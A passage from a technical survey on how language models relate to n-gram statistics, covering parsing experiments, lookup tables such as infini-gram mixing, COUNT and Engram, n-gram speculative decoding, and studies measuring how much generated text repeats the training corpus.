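Prompt matching helps most when the corpus contains little text like the test text. When the corpus is large and from the same sources as the test text, as with the Pile, something other than prompt matching must account for most of what the lookup misses. Prompt matching also helps little on FineWeb's web pages, which seem to repeat themselves less. With GPT-2's tokens, exact matching within the prompt alone was 37.0% accurate on the Pile but only 17.2% accurate on FineWeb.

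The way Induction-Gram combines its parts probably hides some of the benefit. It uses an exact match from the corpus or the prompt only if the effective n is above 8 or 9, depending on the tokenizer, and otherwise uses only fuzzy matching in the prompt. The median effective n in the original infini-gram test was 7, so Induction-Gram may not use the corpus for most tokens. That would explain how adding information could lower accuracy on FineWeb. A weighted average of the two predictions might do better.

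However, fuzzy matching doesn't rely on counts alone. Its similarity scores come from a transformer with three or four layers that learned from a larger language model. The transformer adds little on the Pile, where fuzzy matching by itself scores 38.7%, barely more than exact matching. It contributes much more on FineWeb, where fuzzy matching raises accuracy from 17.2% to 25.2%.

### Summing over possible parses

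A grammar can make a word depend on the structure of the whole sentence. If the grammar is known, the inside-outside algorithm gives the correct probabilities for a missing word by adding up all the ways of parsing the sentence. A small invented grammar shows how it works:

| Category | Expands to |
| --- | --- |
| Sentence | Phrase + Verb (0.5), or Noun + Action (0.5) |
| Phrase | Adjective + Noun |
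| Action | Verb + Noun |
| Adjective | old (0.5), tired (0.5) |
| Noun | man (0.4), boats (0.4), old (0.2) |
| Verb | sleeps (0.8), man (0.2) |

The task is to predict the word that follows "old man". These two words could be an adjective and a noun, as in "old man sleeps", or a noun and a verb, as in "old man boats", meaning that old people operate boats.

The **inside pass** works upwards from the words. For each stretch of known words, it calculates the probability that each category would produce that stretch. A Phrase produces "old man" with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A Noun produces "old" with probability 0.2, and a Verb produces "man" with probability 0.2.

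The **outside pass** works down from the sentence and calculates how well each category for the missing word fits everything around it. If the third word is a Verb, the first two must be a Phrase, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it is a Noun, the last two words form an Action. A sentence that starts with the noun "old" and continues with an Action has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and multiplying by 0.2 for the verb "man" gives 0.02.

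The third word is therefore a Verb with probability 0.1/0.12, or 5/6, and a Noun with probability 1/6. Multiplying these by the word probabilities and adding the results for each word gives 67% for "sleeps", 23% for "man", 7% for "boats" and 3% for "old".

Trigram counts would give the same answer for such short sentences. In longer sentences, the number of possible contexts and parses grows very quickly. The algorithm remains practical because it computes the result for each stretch once and reuses it in every parse that contains that stretch.

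### Evidence that transformers learn to parse

Parley (2026) trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict the last symbol of sentences from a random grammar (*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*). The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, so sentences have 8 to 27 symbols. The tests used only 27-symbol sentences, in which every expansion has three symbols. About one in 8,000 training sentences is this long, and the grammar can produce more than 10^16 sentences of this length, so a model can't succeed by memorizing whole sentences.

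The loss fell in stages. Parley's formulas predict the loss at each one, compared with 2.08 nats for random guessing:

| Training steps at a typical checkpoint | What the network uses | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | The last two symbols | 1.21 |
| 16,384 | The last two symbols, plus the knowledge that they belong to a three-part rule | 0.69 |
| 262,144 | The lowest two levels of rules | 0.35 |
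| 2,097,152 | All three levels | 0.26 |

At first, the network can't determine whether the missing symbol completes a group of three or a group of two with an unrelated symbol in front, so its predictions have to cover both cases. In the test sentences, recognizing the group before the last one removes this ambiguity and reduces the number of likely candidates from about 3.4 to 2. Each further level of rules eliminates more candidates.

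The network matches these values, so it predicts as well as the algorithm would, but it may work differently. Parley therefore trained simple classifiers to read the grammar's hidden symbols from the network's vectors. The classifiers could first read the symbol above the second-to-last group at the second stage in the table, and they could first read the symbols needed for the third and fourth stages at those stages.

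The order of the layers also fits the algorithm. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the highest hidden symbol that Parley tested became readable around the middle layer. The information needed to predict the missing word then improved gradually through the second half. This resembles an inside pass followed by an outside pass. Early in training, only the first few layers improved the prediction. Networks trained only on sentences with three-part expansions, where the groups are always in the same places, didn't develop these two halves. In those with three layers, each layer lowered the loss to what could be achieved with one more level of rules.

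This is good evidence that the network builds hidden structure and uses it for prediction, but weaker evidence for inside-outside in particular. The classifiers show that the hidden symbols are present, but Parley didn't change the symbols to see whether the prediction changed. Also, with the settings used, a complete sentence almost always has only one possible tree, so a network that found this tree without weighing alternatives by their probability would do about as well. A better test would use a grammar in which many whole sentences have several trees with different probabilities.

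### The prompt, the corpus and hidden structure

"N-gram statistics" can refer to counts in the prompt or in the training corpus, and a transformer can also predict from structure that short counts of either kind don't capture. In Edelman and colleagues' experiment, the network's final method relies on counts in the prompt, and the network retains only how to count from training. In Parley's experiment, the grammar never changes, so the early trigram stage reflects statistics of the training corpus. Later, the same network uses hidden symbols that don't appear in the text.

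Changing the prompt can help distinguish predictions based on prompt counts, corpus counts of short n-grams, and hidden structure. If "fep" replaces "wug" after "dax" early in a prompt, a later prediction based on prompt counts changes from "wug" to "fep", while one based on the corpus counts stays the same. A prediction based on hidden structure can differ between two sentences even if their last few words and the counts for those words are identical.

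Nguyen's rules and the ∞-gram model count n-grams only in the corpus, so when a transformer's predictions differ from theirs, it may still be using n-grams from the prompt. For example, once a story has mentioned Roxy, an induction head can complete the name from the prompt, even if the name is rare in the corpus.

The distinction depends on corpora being finite. With unlimited text, counting what followed each complete prompt would give the best possible prediction in all these experiments.

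### From invented languages to text

Prompt matching clearly also occurs in real language models, though not only as counting. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for induction heads in OLMo 2, Pythia and two Llama models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found heads that copy single tokens, and others that attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word.

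Llama-2 7B could no longer repeat nonsense when its token-copying heads were disabled, but it could still translate lists of words. Disabling the word-level heads impaired translation but not the copying of nonsense. Without 32 of its token-copying heads, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. The separation between the two kinds of head was less clear in Pythia. Translation uses the prompt without repeating what followed a word earlier, so a count of the prompt's tokens can't explain translation.

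Akyürek and colleagues also built n-gram heads into networks with 340 million parameters and trained them on ordinary text, which lowered perplexity by up to 6.7%. Counting n-grams in the prompt evidently helps predict natural language, and these networks hadn't learned to do it perfectly without the added heads.

The results on grammar are harder to transfer to English. Parley's language has eight meaningless symbols, and a model can predict it well only by learning its rules. English offers many other clues, such as which words tend to occur together, so a transformer may need much less parsing to predict it well. The 1996 thesis *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* describes a grammar-learning program that beat n-gram models on text from artificial grammars but not on natural text. Transformers may avoid that failure because they can combine grammar with knowledge of particular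 words. But nobody has a complete probabilistic grammar of English, so the correct loss for each stage can't be calculated for real text as it was for Parley's language.

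## Giving a neural model an n-gram table

Engineers mostly add n-gram tables to neural models to make them cheaper or faster, but the resulting hybrids also provide evidence about how networks learn and use n-gram statistics. If a network had already learned the n-gram statistics of its training text, adding a table of them wouldn't improve its predictions. If a table can take over part of a network's work without making its predictions worse, that part was probably lookup.

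### Mixing lookup with a neural model

Liu and colleagues combined the ∞-gram model with neural language models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities:

P(*w*) = λ × P(∞-gram)(*w*) + (1 − λ) × P(neural)(*w*)

They used one value of λ when the longest match had a single continuation in the corpus and another when it had several, because lookup is more accurate when there is only one. They chose both values to minimize perplexity on validation text.

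Suppose λ is 0.2 and the lookup gives one token a probability of 1. If that token comes next and the network gave it 0.05, the mixture gives it 0.24, which lowers the loss on that token by 1.57 nats. If the network gave it 0.9, the mixture gives it 0.92, which lowers the loss by 0.02 nats. When the lookup is wrong, the token that actually comes next loses a fifth of its probability, which raises the loss by 0.22 nats whatever the network predicted. The gain therefore comes mostly from tokens that the lookup predicts correctly and the network gives a low probability, and there may not be many of them.

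These are the results on the Pile's test set:

| Neural model | Corpus for lookup | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with lookup | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Pile | 22.86 | 13.58 | 42% |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | Pile | 14.08 | 10.79 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Pile | 8.61 | 7.36 | 16% |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | Pile | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
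| Llama-2, 7 billion | Pile | 5.83 | 5.06 | 16% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | Pile | 4.65 | 4.20 | 12% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | Pile and RedPajama | 4.65 | 3.95 | 19% |

The reductions are shares of the distance to a perplexity of 1, which a perfect predictor would have, so they are a little larger than ordinary percentages. For example, the drop from 14.08 to 10.79 would be 23% as an ordinary percentage.

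GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, the same text used for the n-gram lookup, so they give the cleanest test of whether a neural model has already learned what the counts contain. The lookup still improved their predictions, so they hadn't learned all of it. The gain is smaller for larger models, and is about 0.11 nats per token for GPT-J. GPT-2 was trained on other web text, and its smallest version gained much more than a GPT-Neo model of about the same size, probably in good part because the lookup used text that GPT-2 had never seen.

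### How much of the gain comes from near-copies

The largest reduction that Liu and colleagues report, 73%, comes from SILO, a family of 1.3-billion-parameter models that learned only from text with permissive licences. The table compares the SILO model with the narrowest training set, which was limited to public-domain text, and the one with the widest:

| Test text | Narrowest training set | Widest training set |
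| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 28.42 → 14.44 (51%) | 10.76 → 8.41 (24%) |
| Enron company emails | 15.71 → 4.85 (73%) | 11.52 → 4.44 (66%) |
| Descriptions of medical research grants | 27.94 → 16.00 (44%) | 14.81 → 10.33 (32%) |

The 73% gain is thus for a small model on an unfamiliar kind of text, with a lookup corpus that contains other emails from the same company. Emails also contain many signatures, disclaimers and quoted messages, which the overlap filter can let through.

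In a separate test with Llama-2, Liu and colleagues limited the lookup corpus to the part of the Pile from the same source as the test text. This worked about as well as the full Pile, so almost all of the improvement came from documents from that source.

On Wikipedia articles from April to August 2023, which are newer than either lookup corpus, the reduction for Llama-2 13B was between 0% and 6%, depending on the month. With the same corpora, it was 23% on the Pile's test set. Most of the 23% therefore seems to depend on text very close to the test documents, though new encyclopedia articles may also contain less repeated text than the Pile's code and emails.

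Using only two fixed weights may leave out some of the useful information in the counts. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to set λ for each token from the length and frequency of each matching ending. With this classifier, the reduction on the new articles rose to between 3% and 20%.

The mixture improved perplexity, but in preliminary experiments Liu and colleagues found that it might not help with open-ended generation and could even harm it. The lookup sometimes proposed completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then drifted off topic. The example above shows how perplexity can improve when generation doesn't. A wrong lookup adds 0.22 nats to the loss when the mixture scores existing text, but when the mixture generates text, it has a 20% chance of writing the wrong token and then has to continue from it.

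### Feeding counts in at the start

A network can't correct an n-gram table's predictions if they are combined with its own only at the output. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) supplies the counts at the input instead. For each context length from one to six tokens, its table lists the most frequent next tokens and their Stupid Backoff scores. COUNT takes the vector that the network's output layer uses for each listed token, multiplies it by that token's Stupid Backoff score, sums the results, and averages the sums over the six lengths. In the toy corpus, the entry for "dog" would be half the vector for "slept" plus half the vector for "ate". COUNT adds the average to the current token's own vector before the first layer, so every later layer can use or override the table's predictions.

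Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Ordinary transformers needed 46% to 89% more computation than COUNT to reach the same validation loss. The advantage was smaller, at 6% to 56%, on the reference answers to 74 sets of test questions. COUNT also did better than mixing the same counts in at the output. Training a network with output mixing from the start was no better than adding the mixing after training.

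The n-gram counts cover a corpus of roughly 6 trillion tokens, while the largest model trained on at most about 51 billion. The table may therefore help because it covers more text, rather than because networks fail to absorb n-gram statistics from the text they train on. The comparison with extra computation even suggests that these networks could have made up the difference if they had been larger or trained for longer. Separating the two explanations would require counting n-grams only in the network's training text.

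The experiments give clearer evidence that the trained networks use the counts as frequency information. Without retraining the networks, Magnusson and colleagues blended in tables from mathematical, biomedical or legal text at a weight of one quarter. The loss on test questions from the same field fell in all three cases, although accuracy rose on average only for mathematics and law. If the networks had treated the table's output as an arbitrary label for each phrase, new counts should have made their predictions worse.

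### A table of learned vectors

Engram, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, also looks up the last few tokens in a table, but the table contains vectors instead of counts of the words that came next. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) train these vectors from scratch along with the rest of the network. The vector for "Princess of Wales" contains whatever helped the network most, which could be information about the person.

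At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple". A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10^15 three-token sequences, far too many for each to have its own table row. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that scramble the token numbers into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row. To reduce the effect of these collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table. Two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in all eight. Engram then joins the vectors from all 16 tables into one vector, *e*.

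The network decides how much of this to use with a gate:

α = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *h* is the network's own vector at that position, which already reflects earlier text, and *k* is a transformed version of *e*. Both are rescaled first, and *d* is the number of entries in each. σ turns the result into α, a number between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies another transformed version of *e* by α, applies a small further adjustment, and adds the result to the network's vector. Engram looks up the same row for "by the way" in "By the way, I called" and "She was annoyed by the way he parked", but a low α can keep the idiomatic meaning from affecting the second sentence.

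The gates tend to open at the ends of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". But Cheng and colleagues chose which gates to display by how well they tracked such patterns, and say that some of the others show nothing interpretable.

Other recent designs vary these choices. The formula in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) averages the n-gram vectors with the token's own vector, without a gate. Cheng and colleagues found that Engram gained much more from the same amount of memory than a design of this kind. In *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use a separate network to compute vectors for frequent n-grams and store the results. A model using these stored vectors outperformed a 1.9-billion-parameter baseline with half the computation per token. Hashing and gating both appear in *On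 the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a study of design choices for a successor in Alibaba's Qwen family.

Magnusson and colleagues compared COUNT with a learned table of hashed two- and three-token sequences. For a given number of learned parameters, COUNT usually had the lower loss. Next-token counts can therefore do at least as well as learned vectors, although COUNT's largest table took up 797 GB and the learned one about 2 GB.

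### What the learned table takes over

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks called experts. They removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and gave the freed parameters to the table. The models with and without the table each had 26.7 billion parameters, used about the same computation per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

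| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on the Pile | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| Short factual questions (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

The gain was larger on reasoning problems than on trivia, although one would expect a phrase table to help most with facts. Some of these differences may be noise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so three percentage points is about five problems, and a model with a table more than three times as large scored only 38.4%. The difference was larger on long texts. In a test of retrieving several facts hidden in a long document, a model with Engram scored 97.0% and the expert-only model scored 84.2%, although the two had the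 same loss before training on long texts.

Cheng and colleagues think that an ordinary network uses its first layers to reassemble familiar phrases. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model's vector for the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented the country in the first two layers, the title by layer 4, and Diana only at layer 6. A table can supply the phrase at once, leaving later layers free for other work and attention free for distant text.

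Two measurements support this. When Cheng and colleagues turned each layer's vectors directly into predictions, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final prediction in the Engram model than in the expert-only model. The vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model also most resembled those at about layer 12 of the expert-only model. But they made this second comparison at the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most, so it doesn't show that the model gains seven layers on ordinary words.

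The share of parameters that a table can replace is better evidence about lookup. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues varied how they divided the parameters that are inactive for any given token between experts and the table. Giving 20% to 25% to the table worked best, and lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711 in the larger of two sizes. Even with about 60% in the table, which uses only two or three tokens of context, the model did as well as with experts alone. Beyond that point the loss rose, as one would expect if the experts also did work that depends on more context.

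Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. On TriviaQA it kept 29%, which is a score of about 15%, compared with 48.8% for the model that never had a table. Training had evidently put facts in the table that would otherwise have gone into the experts. The drop in scores may overstate how much the table holds, since the rest of the network was never trained to work without it.

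These results show that a large part of a network's stored knowledge can be looked up using short phrases, but not that the knowledge consists of n-gram statistics.

### Letting a large model check n-gram guesses

Speculative decoding provides a more direct measure of agreement. A large model needs one pass to generate each token, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. A predictor that takes less compute, called the drafter, proposes a few tokens, and the large model accepts them up to the first one it rejects. The final text follows the same probabilities as text the large model generates alone.

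If the drafter picks token *w* from its distribution *q*, the large model, with distribution *p*, accepts *w* with probability *p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*), or always if that ratio is above 1. The average acceptance rate is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of *p* and *q*. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) notes that this equals 1 minus the variational distance between *p* and *q*. For "tired dog" in the first section, the distance between backoff and the invented transformer was 0.25, so the transformer would accept 75% of backoff's drafts. If the large model always chooses its most likely token, the acceptance rate for the drafter's first choice is the top-1 agreement between the drafter and the large model.

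A drafter can look for matches in the prompt or in a separate body of text, and *Scaling Up, Speeding Up* (2025) describes methods of both kinds. The n-gram drafter that Ranjan and Venkitesh (2026), in *Hybrid Spark*, tested searches only the prompt and the text generated so far. It finds an earlier occurrence of the last 5 to 15 tokens, prefers the longest match, and copies up to 15 of the tokens that came next. The large model was Qwen3-4B. These are its acceptance rates for each token, given that it had accepted all the tokens before it:

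| Text | N-gram drafter, first token | N-gram drafter, fifteenth token | Neural drafter, each of seven tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code editing | 88% | 97% | 92–96% |
| General text | 76% | 96% | 69–74% |

The n-gram figures count only steps with a match. On general text, fewer than a tenth of steps had a match, so the 76% is weak evidence about most tokens. On chat, adding the n-gram drafter to the neural one barely changed the number of accepted tokens.

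Copying becomes more reliable once it has started, because each accepted token is further evidence that the model is repeating the passage. When the match was longer than 30 tokens, the model accepted over 99% of the drafts at every position. When the two best matches continued differently, it accepted the first token only 24% of the time, compared with 81% otherwise.

Ranjan and Venkitesh used these features to estimate, before the large model checks a draft, how likely it is to accept each token. The formula was fitted on general text, and its estimates on a code-editing test were off by about 3 percentage points on average. Deciding when to trust a match this way doesn't require the model's prediction, whereas choosing among Nguyen's 610 rules does. However, the method applies only where the text repeats itself.

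Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that speed also depended on the type of text. Drafting from the prompt was generally less effective than neural drafting for news summaries, chat and school mathematics. It beat the neural drafters EAGLE and EAGLE-3 on two 8-billion-parameter models for code editing, where much of the output repeats the input.

Nguyen's measurements give a rough idea of the acceptance rate for drafts from a corpus. The average distance between plain backoff's predictions and his transformers' is 0.466 on TinyStories and 0.600 on Wikipedia, which implies acceptance rates of 53% and 40% in the same contexts. These rates cover every token, whether or not its context has a long match in the corpus.

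## How much generated text repeats the training corpus

A model whose single-token predictions often match its training corpus might copy long passages, or it might join familiar phrases into sentences nobody has written before. Researchers can find out which it does by searching the corpus for runs of tokens from the model's output.

### Measuring novelty at every length

N-gram novelty is the share of n-grams in a text that don't occur in the training corpus. Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus ("the dog slept", "the dog ate", "the cat slept", "the tired cat slept") writes "the tired dog slept". All four words occur in the corpus, so the novelty for n = 1 is 0%. One of the three bigrams, "tired dog", is new, which gives 33% for n = 2. Both trigrams contain "tired dog", so the novelty for n = 3 is 100%.

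A second measure is the length, for each generated token, of the longest run of tokens that ends there and occurs in the corpus. For "the tired dog slept" the lengths are 1, 2, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. An n-gram is new exactly when the length at its last token is less than n, so these lengths also give the novelty for every n.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found the lengths of the repeated runs with an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows that each stand for one or more tokens. The automaton reads a text one token at a time and keeps track of the longest ending of the text so far that occurs in the corpus. If the next token follows that ending somewhere in the corpus, the automaton has an arrow for it, and the run grows by one token. If not, a fallback arrow leads to a shorter ending, and the automaton looks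 for an arrow for the same token there. After "the tired", the only arrow is for "cat", so reading "dog" sends the automaton back to the start, where a new run begins with "dog".

The automaton's search time per token doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, whereas searches in a suffix array get slightly slower as the corpus grows. But the automaton takes up 29 bytes per corpus token, compared with 7 for infini-gram's index. Merrill and colleagues split the Pile's 334 billion tokens among 30 automata.

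### Pythia and new human writing

Researchers sampled 500 texts of 1,000 tokens from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia without a prompt and compared them with 500 human texts from Reddit and scientific papers. The human texts were all newer than the Pile.

| | Pythia-12B | Newer human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New 2-grams | 8% | 5% |
| New 10-grams | 93% | 98% |
| New 100-grams | 99% | 100% |
| Mean length of the runs found in the Pile | 6.19 tokens | 4.74 tokens |
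| Longest run found in the Pile | 376 tokens | 66 tokens |

Pythia's text is slightly more novel than the human text for n up to 4, and less novel for larger n. Many of the long copied runs are software licences and standard code. One 64-token run from the Apache License occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

A few long copies have a large effect on the mean run length. In a copied passage of 376 tokens, the run length climbs from 1 to 376. These values add up to about 71,000, which raises the mean over 500,000 tokens by 0.14. About ten such passages would account for the whole difference in the mean between Pythia and the human writers.

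The 93% is not evidence against the view that language models are just n-gram models, because a 5-gram model without smoothing never produces a new 5-gram, yet most of its 20-grams would probably be new. The new bigrams are more informative, because raw bigram counts and the ∞-gram model both give them zero probability. But a smoothed n-gram model could still produce them, and some of Pythia's are surely mistakes, since random sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely token.

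### Model size and decoding

Larger models repeat longer runs of tokens from the training corpus, the Pile. The mean run length was about 4.1 tokens for the two smallest Pythia models and 5.07 for the one with a billion parameters. The three models with fewer than a billion parameters all had a lower mean than the human text, so by this measure only the larger models copy more than people do. However, even the smallest model produced a run of 187 tokens.

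The method for choosing tokens, called decoding, matters more. Standard sampling picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature of 0 always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold.

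At a temperature of 0.5, the share of Pythia's 10-grams that were novel fell from 93% to 71%, and the mean run rose to 14.22 tokens. At a temperature of 1.1, the mean run was 4.34 tokens, shorter than in the human text. Greedy decoding lowered the novel share of 10-grams to 69%, but this figure comes from a single document because greedy decoding without a prompt always produces the same text.

Merrill and colleagues also looked at why stricter decoding has this effect. They compared Pythia's loss on tokens that complete an n-gram from the Pile with its loss on tokens that follow a familiar context but make a new n-gram. For n above 10, the loss was about half as large on the first group. Cutting off unlikely tokens therefore mostly removes new continuations. Memorization may not be the only reason for the lower loss, because a continuation that someone has already written is also more likely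 to be sensible.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in the infini-gram paper. They gave models the first 50 tokens of documents from the Pile's validation set and applied the longest-match lookup to the models' continuations. Greedy decoding with Llama-2 70B gave a higher effective n than human text. More random decoding lowered both the effective n and the lookup's accuracy, and nucleus sampling came closest to the human distribution of match lengths. Text from larger models had slightly longer matches and was easier for the lookup to predict, though the lookup's accuracy stayed near its level for human text.

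The lookup's accuracy usually rises with effective n, but in greedy text it jumped up and down, and for Llama-2 7B it dropped sharply at effective n of 20, 24, 28 and 32. Liu and colleagues suspect that the way transformers encode each token's position causes this, but they didn't test it. They calculated that the probability of such drops occurring by chance was below 10^-99. That calculation treats the tokens as independent, but greedy decoding often gets stuck in loops, so a few repetitive texts might be enough to create the pattern.

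### A study with the opposite ranking

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared three continuations of the same opening. One was by the original human author, one by a base model, and one by the same model after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They searched about 600 billion tokens of mostly pre-2023 text for the longest run starting at each word, and averaged the lengths:

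| Kind of text | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Creative fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

Here the human text overlaps most with the corpus in every row, while in Merrill and colleagues' main comparison it overlapped less than Pythia's.

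The two averages measure the same thing, except that one uses words and the other uses tokens. If a run occurs in the corpus, so does every shorter run inside it, so the length of the longest run starting at a position equals the number of matching runs that start there. The same is true of runs ending at a position, which Merrill and colleagues use. Either way, the lengths add up to the total number of matching runs in the text. For "the tired dog slept", the lengths by starting word are 2, 1, 2 and 1, and their mean is again 1.5.

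The corpora matter, mainly because Anand and colleagues' index contains at least some of the human texts. They deliberately included the collection that the scientific abstracts came from, to get an upper bound on matching. The index also has essays from the site that the college essays came from, and Reddit posts from the years when people wrote the stories there. Its news collections start in 2017, after the CNN articles in the test were published, but its general web pages may include copies of those articles. Opinion pieces have the least direct coverage and also show the smallest gap between human and base-model text.

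A rough calculation supports this explanation. In Merrill and colleagues' newer human text, 2% of the 10-grams occur in the Pile. Each 10-gram covers ten tokens, so runs of ten or more tokens can cover at most about 20% of the text. In Anand and colleagues' human news articles, runs of ten or more *words* cover 55% of the text. Their index is less than twice the size of the Pile, and that difference seems too small to explain the higher coverage without copies.

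Merrill and colleagues' own results show the same reversal. They also tested 500 human texts from the Pile's validation set, and the mean run was 29.94 tokens, nearly five times as long as Pythia's. Twelve of these texts occurred in full in the training set, and they account for about 12 of the 29.94 tokens. With the same model, corpus and measure, human text can therefore have much longer runs than the model's text or shorter ones, depending on whether the corpus contains copies of the human text.

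Larger models still repeat long runs more often than people do when the human text is really new to the corpus. Two other studies that took care to avoid such copies support this. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chat models ordinary writing tasks and searched 10 TB of web text for strings of at least 50 characters from the output. Such strings made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. The human texts were newer than the models' training data and absent from the web collection, and more than half of them contained no such string. Human film reviews averaged over 7% overlap, but only because some reviewers had plagiarised.

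In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) scored each text by how much of it lay outside any run of words that matched the documents they searched, for a range of run lengths. Professional writers scored 66% higher than language models on average. Before searching, the researchers removed documents that copied or quoted the human texts. They did not do the same for the model texts, so removing too many documents would have made the writers look more original than they were.

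### Post-training and prompts

Whether post-training reduces copying is less clear. In Anand and colleagues' study, post-trained models overlapped less with the corpus than base models did in all five kinds of text, and copies of the human texts can't explain this gap as directly. But the base models continued the original opening, while the post-trained models were told to write on a topic and begin with a given phrase. This difference could explain some of the gap, because a base model that had memorized an article could continue it more easily from the article's own words.

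Lu and colleagues found the opposite. Post-training lowered their originality score for exact matches by 30%. The two studies' different measures could partly explain the disagreement. A copied passage of 100 words adds 5,050 to the total run length that Anand and colleagues average, while ten separate runs of ten words add only 550. Lu and colleagues' score depends mostly on how many words the matches cover. If post-training replaced a few long copies with many stock phrases, overlap could fall on Anand and colleagues' measure and rise on Lu and colleagues'. However, Anand and colleagues also found less text in runs of ten or more words, so the extra stock phrases would have to be shorter than ten words. The two studies also used different models and prompts, and neither tested this explanation.

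How much a model copies depends heavily on the prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech searched about 6 trillion tokens of training data for matches to the output of OLMo 3 32B, a base model. Without a prompt, 41.4% of the outputs contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens, mostly code and coding exercises. When the prompt was an everyday sentence that wasn't in the training data, fewer than 1% did. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports that unprompted text is also closer in meaning to the training corpus than prompted text.

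With no prompt, a model can start with any kind of document that is common in its corpus, and licences and code are full of repetition. Merrill and colleagues' main results come from unprompted text, so they may overstate the copying a typical user would see. But when the researchers prompted Pythia with 100 tokens from training documents, the mean run rose to 7.56 tokens. An opening from the corpus can lead a model into a passage it has memorized, while an unfamiliar sentence usually doesn't.

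### Showing the matches to users

People who use OLMo can look up matches with OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues released in 2025. It finds every run of tokens in an answer that appears verbatim in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens and can't be extended without losing the match. Runs can't cross the end of a sentence or a line. OLMoTrace multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It highlights these runs and links each one to up to ten training documents. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

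In one example, a user can check the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair by opening web pages with the same wording. In another, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and OLMoTrace found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data.

OLMoTrace keeps one matching run for every 20 tokens of an answer, so even a very original answer gets some highlights, and they don't measure how much the model copied. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document isn't necessarily the cause of the model's wording or evidence that a statement is true. The same phrase may occur in thousands of other documents, or the model may have put it together from shorter phrases.

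Exact matching can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

### New sentences from familiar phrases

N-gram novelty can't measure whether a sentence says something new about a particular situation. The sentence "The mayor was not in the room when the money disappeared" could decide a trial even if every four-word phrase in it already appears on the web. N-gram novelty can also be high for nonsense, since few people have written any given string of unrelated words.

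*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares n-gram novelty with the judgement of 26 professional writers. The writers read passages of fiction by people and language models, and rated whether each of 2,783 expressions made sense, fitted its context and seemed original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The paper measures novelty by how improbable the expression was under the ∞-gram model.

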